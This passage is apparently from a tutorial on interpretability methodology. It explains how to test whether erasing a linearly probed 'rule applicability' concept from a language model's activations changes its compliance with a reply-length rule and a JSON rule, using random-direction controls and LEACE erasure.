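| Fluent replies | 99% | 99% | 83% | 99% |

Compliance falls from 90% to 35% after both the selective and the unselective erasure. If chance is 32%, the share of replies that are short without the rule, the relative loss is (90 − 35) / (90 − 32) = 0.95 for both. But the unselective erasure made replies longer even without the rule. Before erasure, the rule raised the share of short replies by 58 percentage points. It raised the share by 3 points after the selective erasure and by 22 after the unselective one, which therefore left more than a third of the rule's effect in place.

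The researcher should measure how well the model handles refund requests without the rule, because breaking a length limit can itself improve an answer. This also helps detect an erasure that removed "the customer wants a refund" instead of applicability. Such an erasure would lower compliance only for refund requests, as a selective one would, but the model would probably handle those requests worse.

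For the JSON rule, the researcher can reuse the steering test with both output orders. Erasing applicability should switch the format of refund answers under either order, while erasing the tendency to write JSON would produce prose under both.

As with steering, random directions are a weak comparison, at least when the erasure deletes only one or two dimensions out of thousands. Jiang also erased random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and this did almost no damage either. A stronger comparison would erase another real property, such as the topic of the message or the expected length of the reply, by deleting the same number of dimensions. If that lowers compliance just as much, the result isn't specific to applicability.

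### When nothing changes

If compliance stays at 90% after erasure, while a new probe performs at chance, the model may still have the information in nonlinear form or may get it from elsewhere. For example, erasing applicability at the end of the prompt in layer 12 leaves the rule and the message untouched at the earlier tokens, so attention heads in layer 13 can compare them again.

*LEACE* erases a property at every layer in turn. It fits an erasure at the first layer, passes the altered activations to the next layer, and fits a new erasure there, because each edit changes what later layers compute. Erasing part of speech this way from Meta's open model LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method raised the error to 3.24, probably because it also damaged other information.

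For the refund rule, the researcher would also need to erase applicability at every token after the customer's request, including those in the reply. If compliance still didn't change and new probes stayed at chance throughout, the model would not need applicability in a form that a linear probe can detect.
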